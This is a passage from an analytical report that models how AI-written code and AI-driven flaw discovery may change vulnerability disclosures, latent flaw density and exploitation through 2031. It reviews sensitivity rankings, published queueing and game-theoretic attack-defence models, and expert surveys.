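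| Input | Latent density, 2031 | Density of all flaws, hidden or unrepaired, 2031 | Disclosures, 2027 | Disclosures, 2031 | Exploited flaws, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws hidden at the start | 44 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pace of searching | 35 | 14 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| New flaws without AI | 11 | 15 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Density ratio, *r* | 8 | 11 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Code volume, *m* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
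| Share left unrepaired | | 26 | | | |
| Reporting practice | | | 38 | 37 | 5 |
| Response to disclosures | | | | | 24 |
| Attackers' capacity | | | | | 62 |

### The ranking for each target

Search effort and reporting practice together account for 97% of the uncertainty about disclosures in 2027, so better information about AI-written code would hardly improve next year's forecast. If each range in the input table is a 90% interval and the inputs are independent, the 90% interval for 2027 is about 100,000 to 375,000 CVEs, with a central value of 194,000. Both trend projections from the 2026 data, 168,000 and 363,000, fall inside it.

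The pace of searching hardly matters to the 2031 forecast. The number of new flaws accounts for 61% of the uncertainty, and it depends on *r*, *m* and the rate at which people would write flaws without AI. Reporting practice still accounts for 37%, because a change in what organisations catalogue affects the count in every year.

In this model, the main unknowns for latent density are how many flaws are hidden now and how fast people will find them. Together, *r* and *m* contribute only 9%. Code volume has little effect on density because extra code adds lines as well as flaws, but it has a larger effect on the number of hidden flaws. For predicting only whether density will rise or fall from its present level, the number of flaws hidden now hardly matters, and the pace of searching accounts for 63%.

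Repairing flaws cannot affect latent density, because a flaw stops being latent when somebody finds it. But a known, unrepaired flaw is still dangerous. When the forecast counts these flaws too, the share left unrepaired accounts for 26% of the uncertainty, more than *r* does.

The share of flaws left unrepaired is hard to forecast because AI also writes patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a system in a US government contest that found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Sistany argues in *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) that such results overstate progress because test flaws come with a reliable way to trigger them. In practice, he says, the expensive work is often checking that a patch breaks nothing else and adapting it to older versions of the software. He concedes that nobody has published a breakdown of these costs.

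Users' patching records, which Sistany also cites, suggest that organisations have limited capacity to patch. The workload from flaws on CISA's list grew by 78% in a year. Closed cases still took a median of nine days, but the share of listed flaws that organisations left completely untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

Patching speed has a large effect on the number of attacks but almost none on the number of exploited flaws, because the lists count each flaw once. Suppose it takes somewhere between 20 and 60 days for half of systems to be patched, and between 2 and 20 days for attackers to build a working attack. The upper limit for attackers is close to the three weeks that security researchers needed in a 2017 study cited by *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Patching speed then accounts for 39% of the uncertainty about the number of attacks in 2031, attackers' capacity for 36%,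 and the time needed to build an attack for about 3%. These estimates leave out growth in the number of systems that attackers consider worth attacking.

Several of these rankings depend on the chosen ranges. If *r* ranged only from 0.7 to 1.3, its share of the uncertainty about disclosures in 2031 would fall from 22% to 5%. The 62% share for attackers' capacity assumes a range of 1 to 3. With a range of 1 to 1.5, it would be 18%, and the response of exploitation to disclosures would rank first. The result for disclosures in 2027 depends less on these ranges, because even much wider ranges for *r* and *m* would not allow many discoveries in one year.

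### Inputs that interact or change together

The AI-written share *s* is missing from the ranking because changing it has no effect when *r* is 1. It still matters because it determines how much *r* affects the inflow of flaws, an interaction that varying one input at a time does not show. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 2 increases the inflow by a third when AI writes a fifth of the code, but triples it when AI writes four-fifths. If the central value of *s* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, *r* would account for 48% of the uncertainty about disclosures in 2031 and would be the most important input.

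Inputs can also be correlated. A better model may write safer code and find flaws faster, so *r* would fall as *b* rises. In the scenarios, latent density in 2031 is 0.013 with safer code and fast discovery and 0.093 with worse code and slow discovery, a sevenfold difference. The opposite pairings give 0.052 and 0.026, a twofold difference. If safer code tends to coincide with faster discovery, treating *r* and *b* as independent understates the uncertainty in the density forecast.

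The same correlation narrows the forecast of disclosures. For 2027, the two likely pairings give 290,000 and 120,000 disclosures, and the unlikely ones give 335,000 and 105,000. Safer code slightly reduces the number of flaws to find while better tools increase the number found, so the two changes partly offset each other.

Faster discovery may also outpace repair. Suppose makers can repair 150,000 flaws a year and AI-written code is as safe as human code. With slow discovery, they keep up. With fast discovery, they fall behind in the first three years, and at the end of 2031 about 199,000 known flaws are still unrepaired and another 121,000 remain hidden. That total of 320,000 is still lower than the 451,000 hidden flaws under slow discovery, but defenders would need to keep the list of known flaws away from attackers. Sistany notes that a company's record of confirmed, unrepaired flaws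 can be more valuable to an attacker than its source code.

Monte Carlo simulation handles both problems. A computer draws a value for every input at once, runs the model and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can specify that a low *r* tends to come with a high *b*, but has to estimate the strength of that link with hardly any data.

### Published models of attack and defence

Faghani's model is the closest to this one. It also has a stock of hidden flaws that refills, but it adds a limit on repairs and a network of 260 systems through which an intrusion can spread. Faghani raised the search speed to as much as ten times normal and held everything else fixed. At eight times normal, doubling repair capacity left an index of compromised systems at 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. Faster repair did better in this test, although the network had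 a few central hubs and the paper's abstract says separating systems can do more in such networks. All the parameters were synthetic, so neither result is a forecast.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and patching four times as fast, attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, they exploit 13.23.

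The first increase follows from the assumption that four times as many flaws arrive. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 41%, and only the pace increases. In the second case the share rises to 66%, which is a real loss for defenders. Arrivals in this model can be flaws that somebody has just written or just found, so the model can't be used to distinguish careless code from better searching.

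A small change in assumptions can have a disproportionate effect on the result. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, as can happen when criminals share a method. In its starting example, attackers exploit a flaw 34 times on average before it is patched. When AI doubles the capabilities of both attackers and defenders, that average becomes infinite.

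The result depends on whether attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. Each attacker attracts new ones at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the group grows at 0.15, which is slower than the defenders' discovery rate of 0.25. Doubling the rate of attraction but not the rate of departure raises growth to 0.55, which exceeds the defenders' doubled discovery rate of 0.5. A typical flaw still suffers a limited number of attacks, but a few stay hidden long enough to attract so many that the average is infinite.

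The infinite result assumes that attackers leave no faster than before. If AI also doubled the rate at which they leave, the paper's formula would give 6.6 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. Cosandal and colleagues' second model, in which attackers gradually lose interest, has no threshold at which the result becomes infinite. To use the first model, a forecaster would need to know how long attackers stay with a target, which the lists of exploited vulnerabilities don't record.

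*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) addresses the release of a new AI model. The developer chooses how much access to give a defender and an attacker, who then race to patch or exploit a fixed set of flaws over a limited number of rounds. This may help a developer decide whether to give defenders a head start. Because no new flaws are added, it can't show what happens after defenders have cleared the old ones.

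*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models harm rather than flaws, using nine attack scenarios. Harm in each scenario is the number of attackers multiplied by their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one scenario, a ransomware attack on small companies. A language model simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios.

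The estimated harm was higher with current AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the uncertainty about total harm, and none dominated. They did not model how defenders might respond, so their results can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Their simulation draws all the inputs from one expert at a time, which preserves the tendency of pessimistic experts to give pessimistic estimates for every input.

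### Expert surveys and forecasting questions

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026. Of these, 81% thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability listed, but 57% expected it to favour attackers in the near term. Both could be right if attackers adopt AI sooner, which would mean a high value for attackers' capacity in the forecast above.

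According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in a survey from May and June 2026 expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the increase. Losses could therefore triple without any change in the number of software flaws, so the survey's loss forecast is a poor check on a forecast of exploited vulnerabilities.

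Short-term questions about the lists themselves are a better check. For Metaculus' *How many known vulnerabilities will the U.S. Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Security Agency ...*, 131 forecasters estimated how many entries CISA would add to its list in July 2026. They gave a 58% probability to 18 to 27 additions and 22% to 28 or more. A series of such questions would show within a year whether forecasters' probabilities match the outcomes, whereas nobody can check an estimate for 2031 until 2031 is over.

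### The objection of false precision

The scenario tables arguably give guesses three-digit precision. The starting stock of 350,000 rests on a discovery rate that might be wrong by a factor of two, and a new model could reveal kinds of flaws that no current tool detects. Using a single discovery rate for all software is also unrealistic. In the Glasswing study, outside researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, so outside attention can shift from one firm's code to another's.

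Murray and colleagues accept much of this criticism of their work and advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. In their study, human experts' estimates of total harm could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities of success, so the gap came mostly from quantities such as the number of attackers. Readers could not have seen this from a verbal forecast that AI will "significantly increase" cybercrime.

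A rough model can also help researchers decide what to measure. In the illustration, the top of the combined range for latent density in 2031 is about nine times the bottom. Learning *r* exactly would reduce that ratio only to about eight. Repeated independent searches of a representative sample of software would reduce it to about five and a half if they could narrow the range for the starting stock to a factor of 1.5 from bottom to top. But a trial that measured *r* would help considerably in forecasting disclosures in 2031, especially if AI will be writing most code by then.

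*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twenty leaders and experts ranked research into secure code generation fifth in importance for AI security. The illustration supports that priority for the long run, though the benefit would barely show in the CVE count for the first year or two. The unrepaired share would be much easier to measure than *r* or the hidden stock. Sistany notes that most organisations already have counts of the flaws they identified and the flaws they fixed, but rarely calculate the ratio when they release a product. He adds that the ratio is meaningless unless they also state what they scanned, because a company can improve it by looking for fewer flaws.
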